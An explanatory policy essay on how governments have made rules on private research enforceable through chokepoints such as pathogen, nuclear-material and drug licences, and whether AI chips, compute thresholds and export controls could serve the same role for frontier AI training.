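# How governments made rules on private research enforceable, and whether the same levers exist for AI training

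## Why rules on private research need a point of control

Governments regulate some scientific research because it can injure participants, let a pathogen escape, or produce a method that others misuse. These rules are harder to enforce on a private firm that funds its own research than on a university that depends on public grants or a manufacturer with goods on sale. The firm sells nothing while it experiments, and no public funder can ask to see its records. Companies now train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models this way, so AI policy faces the same enforcement problem.

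A regulator can check a toy's safety by buying one and taking it apart, but research happens out of public view and offers no comparable object to inspect. An abandoned project may leave no public trace, and the harm can come before anyone has a product to sell. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes one case. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, having altered them as embryos to make them more resistant to HIV. Other researchers had known of the project and had not stopped it. The work broke the rules of China's health and science ministries, and the scientist later received a three-year prison sentence. But the punishment came after the births, and the children can pass the edits on to their descendants.

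AI development is at least as hard to observe from outside. Heim, Fist and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that it takes place largely inside private companies, and that governments often rely on the companies' own reports, though the companies have growing reasons to obscure the results. When the paper was written, neither the 2023 American executive order on AI (since revoked) nor the European Union's AI Act had produced a practical system of spot checks.

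Heavier penalties often cannot make up for a low chance of detection, because the fine needed would be more than the firm could pay. A penalty's deterrent effect is roughly its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a forbidden project would earn a firm $50 million, and officials catch one such project in twenty. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make the project unprofitable on average, and a firm with assets of $100 million cannot pay that. Secrecy makes the problem worse by lowering the chance of detection.

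The alternative is to control a chokepoint, which is something a research project needs and that a government can watch, withhold or take back. There are two kinds of control. An upstream lever acts before or during the research, through what the research uses. Under the American select agent programme, for example, a laboratory must register before it may hold certain dangerous pathogens. A downstream lever acts on what the researcher hopes to gain afterwards, such as a sale, a paper or a patent. For example, a drug regulator may refuse to approve a medicine because the trials behind it broke the rules. A downstream lever works only if the researcher expects it and cares about losing the reward, so it has little effect on someone who does not want the reward.

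### Gatekeepers

Private parties as well as officials can control a chokepoint. A private party that can stop misconduct by refusing its goods or services, such as a supplier, is called a gatekeeper. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases, and banks must verify their customers and act against illicit flows of money. Heim and colleagues cite both as precedents for AI.

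The standard account of when to conscript one comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but who could prevent it. The cases in view included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet:

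- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Market alternatives are likely to be the weak point of most schemes. Kraakman (1998), in a later survey of the field, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, wrote that success against deliberate wrongdoing depends in large part on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. If nine suppliers refuse a suspect order and a tenth fills it, the rule has done little more than move some business to the tenth supplier.

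The burden of detecting misconduct depends on what the law expects the gatekeeper to notice. In Zittrain's summary, Kraakman distinguished a whistleblower, who alerts the authorities, from a bouncer, who turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone, who knows a client well enough to watch and influence complicated conduct. A chemical supplier can act as a bouncer by checking a buyer's name against a list. Judging whether the buyer's experiment is safe takes a chaperone's knowledge, which few suppliers have. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, since every check makes it somewhat harder for honest customers to deal with the gatekeeper.

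The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) calls gatekeeper liability difficult if not impossible to justify to sceptical policymakers. Its defenders have to show that adding a gatekeeper deters wrongdoing more cheaply than holding the individuals and the company liable, which depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. This objection is strongest where direct liability works tolerably well. It is weaker for secret research by a firm that could never pay for the damage, but even then someone has to show that the gatekeeper would notice what the firm was doing.

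Gatekeepers can also disappear. Early file-sharing services depended on central websites or companies, which a court could order to shut down or change. By 2006 the newest software connected users directly. Grokster Ltd., a company that distributed file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain judged that the defeat had no practical effect on the spread of such software. With the intermediary gone, he expected regulators to turn to a less palatable target, the software's developers.

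### Five tests for a lever

Kraakman was writing about fraud and other white-collar wrongdoing. For research, it also matters whether the control takes effect before the danger arises, and whether it binds firms that have no dealings with the government or that work in another country. Together with Kraakman's concerns, these two questions give five tests for any lever.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
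| Need | Can the research go ahead without this thing? |
| Visibility | Can the state see who has it? |
| Denial | Can the state, or a gatekeeper, withhold it or take it back? |
| Timing | Does the control act before the danger arises? |
| Reach | Does it bind firms that take no public money, and firms abroad? |

A lever can fail one test and still be useful. A condition on a government grant, for example, governs the firms that apply, even though it doesn't affect those that never do. Failing the test of need is more serious, because a firm that doesn't need the controlled thing can easily avoid the rule, however well the state tracks that thing.

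Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, shows how the tests work. It passes the need test outright, since nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it. Its visibility is good but imperfect, because it is a physical substance that takes large industrial plants to make, but governments have hidden such plants. The United States took denial as far as a state can. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as Vermeer describes it, gave a public body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material. The timing is also favourable, because the material has to be produced before a bomb can be built.

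Reach is difficult to achieve. The Act bound every firm inside the United States, whether or not it took public money, but it did not bind the Soviet Union, which tested a weapon in 1949. Extending controls abroad took decades of diplomacy, which produced an international agency in 1957, a non-proliferation treaty in 1968, and a group of supplier countries that has coordinated restraints on transfers since 1974. North Korea still built weapons. But President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and Vermeer counts only ten that ever did, including South Africa, which gave them up. The count alone does not show how much of this is due to control of the material and how much to alliances or fear of retaliation.

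### How developers make and use an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A developer starts with pretraining. Software splits an enormous body of text, including computer code, into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the software measures the error, calculates which way each weight should move to reduce it, and adjusts every weight slightly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) remarks on how broad the resulting abilities are for such a simple objective.

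Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. No ordinary computer could finish that in a useful time. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described data centres with tens of thousands of specialised AI chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies.

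Later training turns the raw predictor into something useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or they set it tasks, score its attempts and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage can change what a model can and will do, so the results of earlier safety tests may no longer hold.

Training produces a computer file containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the current highest level of capability, can immediately use a new model internally to write software or help with the next round of research. Outsiders may not know about this internal use. Deployment means making the model available to people outside the company. If the developer deploys it as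 a chatbot, or through a connection that other firms' software can call, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weight model. Anyone can then download it, and the downloaded copies can't be recalled.

Rules could apply at several stages along this path. Before training, a government could control chip purchases, data centre construction or the rental of computing power. During training, it could inspect the site or impose duties on developers that use more than a set amount of training compute, known as a compute threshold. Once the weights exist, it could require developers to test the model before using it internally and to protect the weights from theft. It could also require approval before deployment, and afterwards require monitoring or order the developer to withdraw the model.

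Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 for rules during development, at deployment and after it, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly. They considered licences for deployment and, more tentatively, for development. The choice of stage depends on which danger a government has in mind. Approval before deployment comes in time to address misuse by the public, but it may come too late if a thief copies the weights or the model does damage inside the company, just as the prison sentence came too late in the gene-editing case.

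### Controlling things and controlling information

Some of what AI developers need is physical, such as chips, buildings and electricity. The rest is information, namely code, training methods and model weights. Vermeer emphasizes this division when comparing AI with four earlier technologies, and rates them as follows.

| Technology | Security or safety risks | High barriers to competing in development | Controllable physical assets |
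|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |

US export controls on encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the key can read them, show what can go wrong when rules lack an effective point of control. For about two decades, the United States classed encryption products as munitions and restricted the export of strong ones. The controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But motivated users, perhaps the people the security agencies worried about most, still got it, because it was mathematics and software. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and technical standards that allowed for weak "export-grade" encryption left security holes that lasted for decades. Free-speech cases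 weakened the legal basis of the controls, and the government lifted most of the controls within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996.

The United States also guarded its nuclear weapons secrets closely, but it could not take back a secret that had leaked, and a determined country could repeat the research without stealing anything. Vermeer concludes that controls on information are often necessary but not sufficient, and that effective regimes mostly focus on physical things. For AI, Vermeer advises caution about any mechanism that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

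Four cases cannot establish a general law, and Vermeer picked these mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Having a physical asset to control also doesn't guarantee that rules will work. Genetic engineering involves cell cultures, embryos and patients, which can be inspected and are subject to strict laws, but the edited babies were still born. Encryption is an imperfect guide to controlling model weights, because a programmer could write an encryption program on an ordinary computer, whereas a frontier model starts out as a single company's file, produced by a costly process on specialised machines. While that remains true, a government can control the machines before there is a file to copy. Vermeer warns that if developers can one day easily build dangerous models on general-purpose hardware, effective control of the physical assets may no longer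 be possible.

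## Licences to possess pathogens, nuclear material and restricted drugs

The simplest control on a dangerous material is a law against holding it without a licence. Such a law applies equally to a university with a federal grant and a private company spending its own money. A prosecutor must prove that the accused knowingly held a listed material without a licence, but does not have to prove what the experiment was for or whether it was dangerous.

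The United States did not require a licence to possess pathogens until 2002. In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, bought three vials of plague bacteria by post from a culture collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Owning plague was legal, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud for misrepresenting himself to the supplier. He got probation. The following year Congress put shipments of the most dangerous pathogens under federal control. In 2002, after the anthrax letters of the previous autumn had killed five people, Congress extended that control to possession.

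A rule against possessing listed organisms without a licence applies to a scientist who has forgotten an old vial at the back of a freezer, but not to an alarming experiment on an unlisted organism.

### How the select agent programme works

The Federal Select Agent Program has administered the pathogen rules since 2003. Two agencies run it jointly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handles threats to livestock and crops. The figures below come from the program's latest annual report, which covers 2024.

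The rules depend on the list, which names organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat, including ricin and the agents of anthrax, smallpox, plague and foot-and-mouth disease. The agencies review it periodically, and APHIS republished the agricultural part in December 2024, in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication*. Some pathogens that kill a great many people are not on the list, including HIV and those that cause tuberculosis and malaria.

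A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent applies for registration. It must state which agents it will hold, who will have access to them, what work they will do and in which rooms. Officials inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which the laboratory must normally renew at least every three years. The laboratory must amend its registration to add a room or change the aims of a project, and officials approved 960 such amendments in 2024. New applications can take years. One of the seven that the programme approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

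At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held registrations. Companies made up 17%, or about 39, and private non-profits another 5%. The total private share is higher than 22%, because the 36% classed as academic include private universities.

Each person who will have access needs separate approval. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searches electronic records for facts that disqualify someone by law, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful presence in the country. It also checks private organisations. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI identified 18 disqualified applicants during the year, of whom four appealed, all unsuccessfully. A records search won't reveal what a person with a clean record intends to do.

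The sender and recipient must also get approval before each transfer or import of an agent, and the recipient must be registered. Officials approved 231 transfers in 2024. A hospital laboratory that unexpectedly finds a listed agent in a patient's sample does not commit an offence by having it, but it must notify the programme and then register, pass the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy it.

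The Federal Select Agent Program's inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, and they may arrive unannounced. The programme aims to send the laboratory a final inspection report within 30 business days. If inspectors find serious problems, officials can agree a corrective plan with the laboratory, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it for civil fines. Possessing a listed agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The harsher measures are rare. In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one laboratory for a possible fine and notified the FBI of 14 security matters, including a suspicious email.

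Officials must approve a few kinds of experiment in advance, such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors rely on. The programme received two requests for these restricted experiments in 2024 and approved both.

Laboratories also reported 273 releases, a term that covers needlestick injuries and spills inside the building as well as escapes from it. Registered laboratories accounted for 83 of these and unregistered ones for 190. Afterwards, 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment, and nobody fell ill. Of those people, 876 came from unregistered laboratories. Many of them were probably hospital staff who handled a sample on an open bench before anyone knew what was in it.

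The programme reports no deaths among workers in regulated laboratories since 2003, and no illness among the public from their work. This is the programme's own account, and it covers only work subject to the rules. In 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague after working with a weakened strain that the rules exempted.

### Nuclear material, by weight

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms hold special nuclear material under licence. The term means plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. The 1946 Act had kept all such material in public hands. Private firms have been able to own it since 1964, but nobody may possess or transfer it without authorisation. A wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison.

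Inspectors can check a licensee's stock with a set of scales and some chemistry, which is one reason why people who want to control AI chips so often cite uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, requires a report for every shipment or receipt of a gram or more. Holders of more than 350 grams must normally take a physical inventory at least once a year. They compare what the books predict with what they measure:

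inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments and other removals) − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 1,000 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should hold 1,050 kg. If the operator measures 1,048 kg, they have to work out whether measurement error and residue in the pipes can explain the 2 kg unaccounted for.

The strictest security rules for nuclear material apply at 5,000 "formula grams" or more. Formula grams are the weight of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, plus 2.5 times the combined weight of uranium-233 and plutonium. Two kilograms of plutonium are enough to reach the threshold.

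Weighing can fail to reveal a theft, because in a large plant the normal measurement error can exceed the amount a thief would want. In 1965 government auditors could not account for roughly 90 kg of highly enriched uranium at NUMEC, a private fuel maker in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Investigators spent years trying to determine whether someone had diverted it to Israel, but they never settled whether that had happened or whether the uranium had gone out with the waste and lodged in the plant itself.

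### Schedule I drugs

Schedule I of the Controlled Substances Act lists drugs, such as heroin and LSD, that the American government considers open to abuse and without accepted medical use. A scientist who wants to study one must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), renew the registration every year, lock the drug away and keep records for inspectors. A supplier may ship the drug only to fill an official order.

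The applicant must also submit a research protocol, and federal health officials assess the scientist's competence and the merits of the study. A drug licence therefore requires more scrutiny than the basic pathogen licence and takes longer to obtain. Researchers complained about the delays for years.

The HALT Fentanyl Act, signed in July 2025, permanently placed all fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. Illicit chemists had been altering the fentanyl molecule slightly to make drugs that no schedule named, so the Act defines these substances by the kinds of alteration, as a temporary order had done since 2018. The Act also created a faster route for some research. A scientist who already holds a research registration for Schedule I or II can start 30 days after notifying the DEA. If the scientist has no such registration, the DEA must act on the notice within 45 days.

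The faster route is open to studies that certain federal departments run or fund, and to studies of a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for testing in people. A company paying for its own early laboratory work meets neither condition, so it must use the slower route. The government has relaxed the licence requirements mainly for research it can see in another way.

These controls do little to stop traffickers, who never apply for a registration and can make fentanyl without one, from precursor chemicals in hidden laboratories.

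### Thomas Butler's missing vials

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock to investigate. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and said agents had misled him into signing. Nobody established what had happened to the vials. Prosecutors brought 69 charges. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of smuggling plague samples into the country, but convicted him on 47 counts. Of these, 44 concerned money, chiefly payments from drug companies for clinical studies, and three concerned a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the proper export licence. He received two years in prison.

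The new registration rules took effect only weeks after Butler's report, so the trial did not test the possession offence. It did expose the weakness of counting vials. Uranium does not multiply, so a missing kilogram has to be somewhere, but someone could take a trace of a bacterial culture, grow more from it, and leave a full set of vials behind. A gap in the records may also mean only that a scientist used up a sample and forgot to write it down. Of the nine losses that laboratories reported in 2024, one was later found and the other eight were record-keeping errors.

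The prosecution may also have weakened the system by discouraging laboratories from reporting losses. The programme learns of losses largely through such reports, and the case against Butler began with his own. In 2003 the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the Attorney General to warn of the prosecution's effect on other scientists.

### The laboratory in Reedley

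The most instructive failure involved a private company in Reedley, a small Californian town. *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, published in November 2023 by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gives the fullest account. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. She told the FBI, which closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed the building held no weapons of mass destruction. Local officials returned with a warrant in March 2023.

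Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the laboratory, sold COVID-19 tests through a company called Universal Meditech. He was using a false name and was wanted in Canada. According to the committee, he still managed to buy pathogens from respected American laboratories.

CDC staff arrived in May, after the town's congressman intervened. They listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and reported no evidence of select agents. Many vials had no label or carried a code that nobody could read, but the CDC declined to test anything, even after local officials offered to pay. In an email that the committee obtained, CDC officials said that most of what they could identify would not fall under their authority. Local officials later reported finding a freezer marked "Ebola", which is a select agent. They destroyed the biological material under a court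 order, so most of it can never be identified.

The CDC told Newsweek that it "strongly disputes" the criticism, and that it had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own initiative. The committee replied that the city's request and a court order had given the CDC all the authority it needed. Whoever is right about the law, the case shows a problem with any control based on a list. The CDC's powers depended on whether the vials held listed agents, and only a test could settle that.

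The committee objected more broadly to gaps in the rules for pathogens that are not on the list. Citing the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, it pointed out that the United States does not oversee privately funded pathogen research unless the work involves select agents, even if the experiments make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Sellers of unlisted pathogens also did not have to check who was buying, although shoppers must show identification to buy cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine. In 1984 members of an Oregon sect bought salmonella, which is not on the list, from an American laboratory, spread it on salad bars and made more than 700 people ill.

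In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts, which covered fraud, selling misbranded medical devices and making a false statement to the FDA, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, announced in *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. None of the counts was for holding pathogens. His company had sold more than a million faulty tests for nearly $4 million. If it had sold nothing, prosecutors would have had little to charge him with, just as Harris would have been hard to charge in 1995 if he had told the supplier the truth.

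The prosecutors also said that the FDA, the CDC and the FBI had traced the animals and pathogens to a failed attempt to manufacture tests, and that neither posed a risk to humans. The committee had called the risk unknowable. The agencies' explanation is plausible, since a test maker can use disease samples, but the assurance about risk is harder to accept because so many of the vials went untested.

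The aftermath has been slow:

- Reedley and Fresno County had to dispose of the material at a cost of $350,000, relying on a decades-old city ordinance, and to fight a $30 million lawsuit over its destruction. A court has since dismissed the suit, according to an article on the website of the Office of Congressman Jim Costa.
- In early 2026 investigators searched two linked houses in Las Vegas. Slides from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management record 1,266 samples recovered and, at that point, 15 items tested.
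- In November 2026 state officials removed the last material from the Reedley building, once a court had cleared its destruction, as the local radio station KMJ reported in *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today*.
- Zhu has asked for a new trial. The court set that motion for 16 November and sentencing for 14 December 2026, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley*.

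Members of Congress from both parties have proposed making distributors of highly pathogenic agents keep logbooks. The House bill is the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025*, and senators introduced a companion bill, the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026*, in March 2026. A logbook would help officials trace a buyer like Zhu, but it would not stop the sale on its own.

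### A virus made from bought DNA

All of these rules rely on the assumption that a researcher has to get the material from someone who already has it. In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made live horsepox virus without a sample of it, starting from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is related to smallpox but is not considered a serious danger to people. Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta did the work, and Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a company that Lederman headed, paid for it in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine.

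Critics objected that the same approach might recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. A World Health Organization advisory committee noted that the project had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. Evans answered that the world had to accept that such work was possible and decide how to deal with it. In 2002 another team had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, which supported his point. But horsepox has a far larger genome, so his result removed a doubt about whether the method would work for viruses like smallpox.

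Horsepox is not on the American select agent list, and the work took place in Canada, so the select agent rules did not apply. If the virus had been listed, making it in an unregistered American laboratory would have been a crime. The rules also cover DNA that can produce a listed virus by itself. But the earlier safeguards, approved transfers and registered suppliers of cultures, would not have applied, because nobody would have transferred a virus. The company selling the DNA would have been the last outsider able to refuse, so governments have turned to screening by DNA suppliers.

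### The five tests applied

| Test | Listed pathogens | Nuclear material | Schedule I drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Strong, but weakening for viruses that laboratories can build from DNA | Absolute for a nuclear weapon | Strong for lawful research; traffickers make their own |
| Visibility | Good in registered laboratories, poor elsewhere | Good, within measurement error | Good for lawful orders, poor for hidden production |
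| Denial | Officials can refuse transfers and revoke registration, but cannot be sure of recovering every culture | Officials can refuse a licence and recover the material | Officials can refuse registration and seize stock |
| Timing | Before work starts | Before work starts | Before work starts |
| Reach | Every holder in the United States, whoever pays | The same, with treaties and inspections abroad | The same, with treaties that oblige most countries to pass similar laws |

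Possession licences apply earlier than the other levers and reach more widely within a country. They bind a firm before its first experiment, even if it takes no public money and sells nothing.

The registers are incomplete, because the government mainly knows about the people who come forward. Since 2003 officials have learned of at least 100 cases in which select agents or toxins were found in places not registered to hold them. In one case, in 2014, staff clearing a cold-storage room on the government's own National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found six vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus.

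Uranium differs from pathogens and restricted drugs in what a person needs to obtain it. Someone who knows how to enrich uranium still needs ore and a large industrial plant to produce enough for a bomb. For a growing number of viruses, the published sequence and an order of DNA can replace the specimen, so a licence to hold the specimen controls only one of the ways to get the virus.

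## AI chips as a controlled material

Making an advanced AI chip takes a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars, and only a few companies can run such a factory. A university laboratory cannot order the ingredients and put a chip together, the way Evans's team did with horsepox. People looking for a chokepoint in AI development therefore tend to start with the chips.

The fullest case for doing so comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Only compute comes from physical machines, and the paper credits it with four properties that help a regulator:

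- It is detectable, because a large training run often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, but it is much harder to stop someone using an algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and multiply by their speed.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain. A handful of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the circuits.

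A single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington research organisation. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips.

The paper's authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which uses of the lever would be desirable. The paper's examples range from required reports on training compute to a system in which several parties must agree before a risky run can start. It also warns that controls on compute could expose trade secrets, threaten privacy and concentrate power, and it says governments should leave small-scale computing alone.

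### The comparison with uranium

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) draws explicitly on nuclear controls and finds that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

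Enrichment is the closest nuclear parallel to a training run. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, and an enrichment plant passes it through thousands of centrifuges to raise that share. A training run passes text through thousands of chips to produce a model, so the chip corresponds to the centrifuge and the file of weights to the enriched uranium. Nuclear inspectors can guard both the machines and the product. AI controls depend more on guarding the machines, because a thief can copy a file of weights and leave the original in place.

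The parallel between chips and uranium is weaker on other points. A power station consumes its uranium-235, so inspectors can compare what went in with what remains. Training does not use up a chip, so the same chip can be used for many runs. A government could know where every chip was without knowing what the owners had computed with them.

AI chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, which has only a few civilian ones, such as fuel for research reactors. The chips used to train frontier models are also used to answer customers' questions, forecast the weather and help design drugs, and manufacturers sell them by the million. An agency that licensed every chip as strictly as plutonium would spend nearly all its time reviewing applications for harmless uses.

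Chips are, however, easier to control than uranium in two ways. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so a thief cannot skim a little from every batch and hide the loss in measurement error. Uranium-235 also has a half-life of about 700 million years, whereas chips become obsolete within years, so a smuggled stockpile of chips loses most of its military and commercial value even if nobody finds it.

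### How many chips a training run needs

The case for controlling chips depends on how many of them a developer needs, which a short formula gives:

chips needed = total FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A reasonable figure for utilisation, the share of that speed that training software achieves in practice, is 40%. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip therefore contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 chips. Each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the run needs about 45 megawatts.

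Better algorithms reduce these numbers. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then two years from now a developer can match an existing model with a ninth of the compute.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100 chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model today | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Smaller model today | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| Match for the larger model in two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
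| Match for the smaller model in two years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.5 MW |

Training for a year instead of 90 days lowers the number further, so a developer could match the larger model two years later with about 880 chips.

The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, the larger model would need between about 1,200 and 9,800 chips after two years.

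Later evidence is mixed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), attributed most of the historical gain to methods that help more in larger training runs, and concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. That would help regulators, since small runs are the hardest to notice. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR measured overall progress, which also reflects spending on compute, so its figure does not replace Epoch AI's, but it suggests that a threefold yearly gain could now be too low.

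### Export licences, compute thresholds and possession licences

Export licensing controls chips when they cross a border. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The restrictions have changed several times. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, at the start of December 2026 the American government was allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, but not sales of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia had nonetheless stopped selling the H200 there. Export licensing can keep chips from a foreign developer, but it does not limit an American company that trains a model in the United States.

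A compute threshold leaves the chips alone and determines only which developers have legal duties. Three laws now work this way.

| Law | Threshold | Who has the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Providers of models above the threshold, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
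| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers above the threshold, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers above the threshold with yearly revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European law requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not ended. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the weights. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents.

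Governments chose compute because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Belfield calls the threshold a proxy and points out that it spares the many developers whose training runs fall well below it. The threshold also depends on developers counting their own compute. None of the three laws gives officials a way to measure use on the chips themselves, so a company that illegally hid a large run might go unnoticed.

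A domestic possession licence would come closest to the rules for plague bacteria or plutonium. A company would need permission to hold more than a set number of AI chips, whatever it planned to do with them. No country appears to have such a law. The nearest thing to one is an order that the Financial Times reported in September 2025, in which China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. The apparent aim was to favour Chinese suppliers, and the order did not limit how much compute those companies could assemble from other chips.

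Belfield proposes something similar to a possession licence. Governments would let a company accumulate the chips for a frontier training run only if it complied with safety rules, such as giving notice of the run and submitting a risk assessment. Control over chips would then help enforce those rules, much as the threat of losing registration enforces the select agent rules.

Choosing how many chips should require a licence would be hard. A threshold of 3,000 chips would just cover the 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the table. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, a developer could train an equally capable model with only about 360 chips and would not need a licence. Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring in more and more universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

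### Smuggled chips

Export controls give some idea of how well a government can keep track of chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and equates them to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If the chips were all H100s and were assembled on one site, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, or 14 times the Californian threshold. In practice they went to many buyers, and nobody knows the true total.

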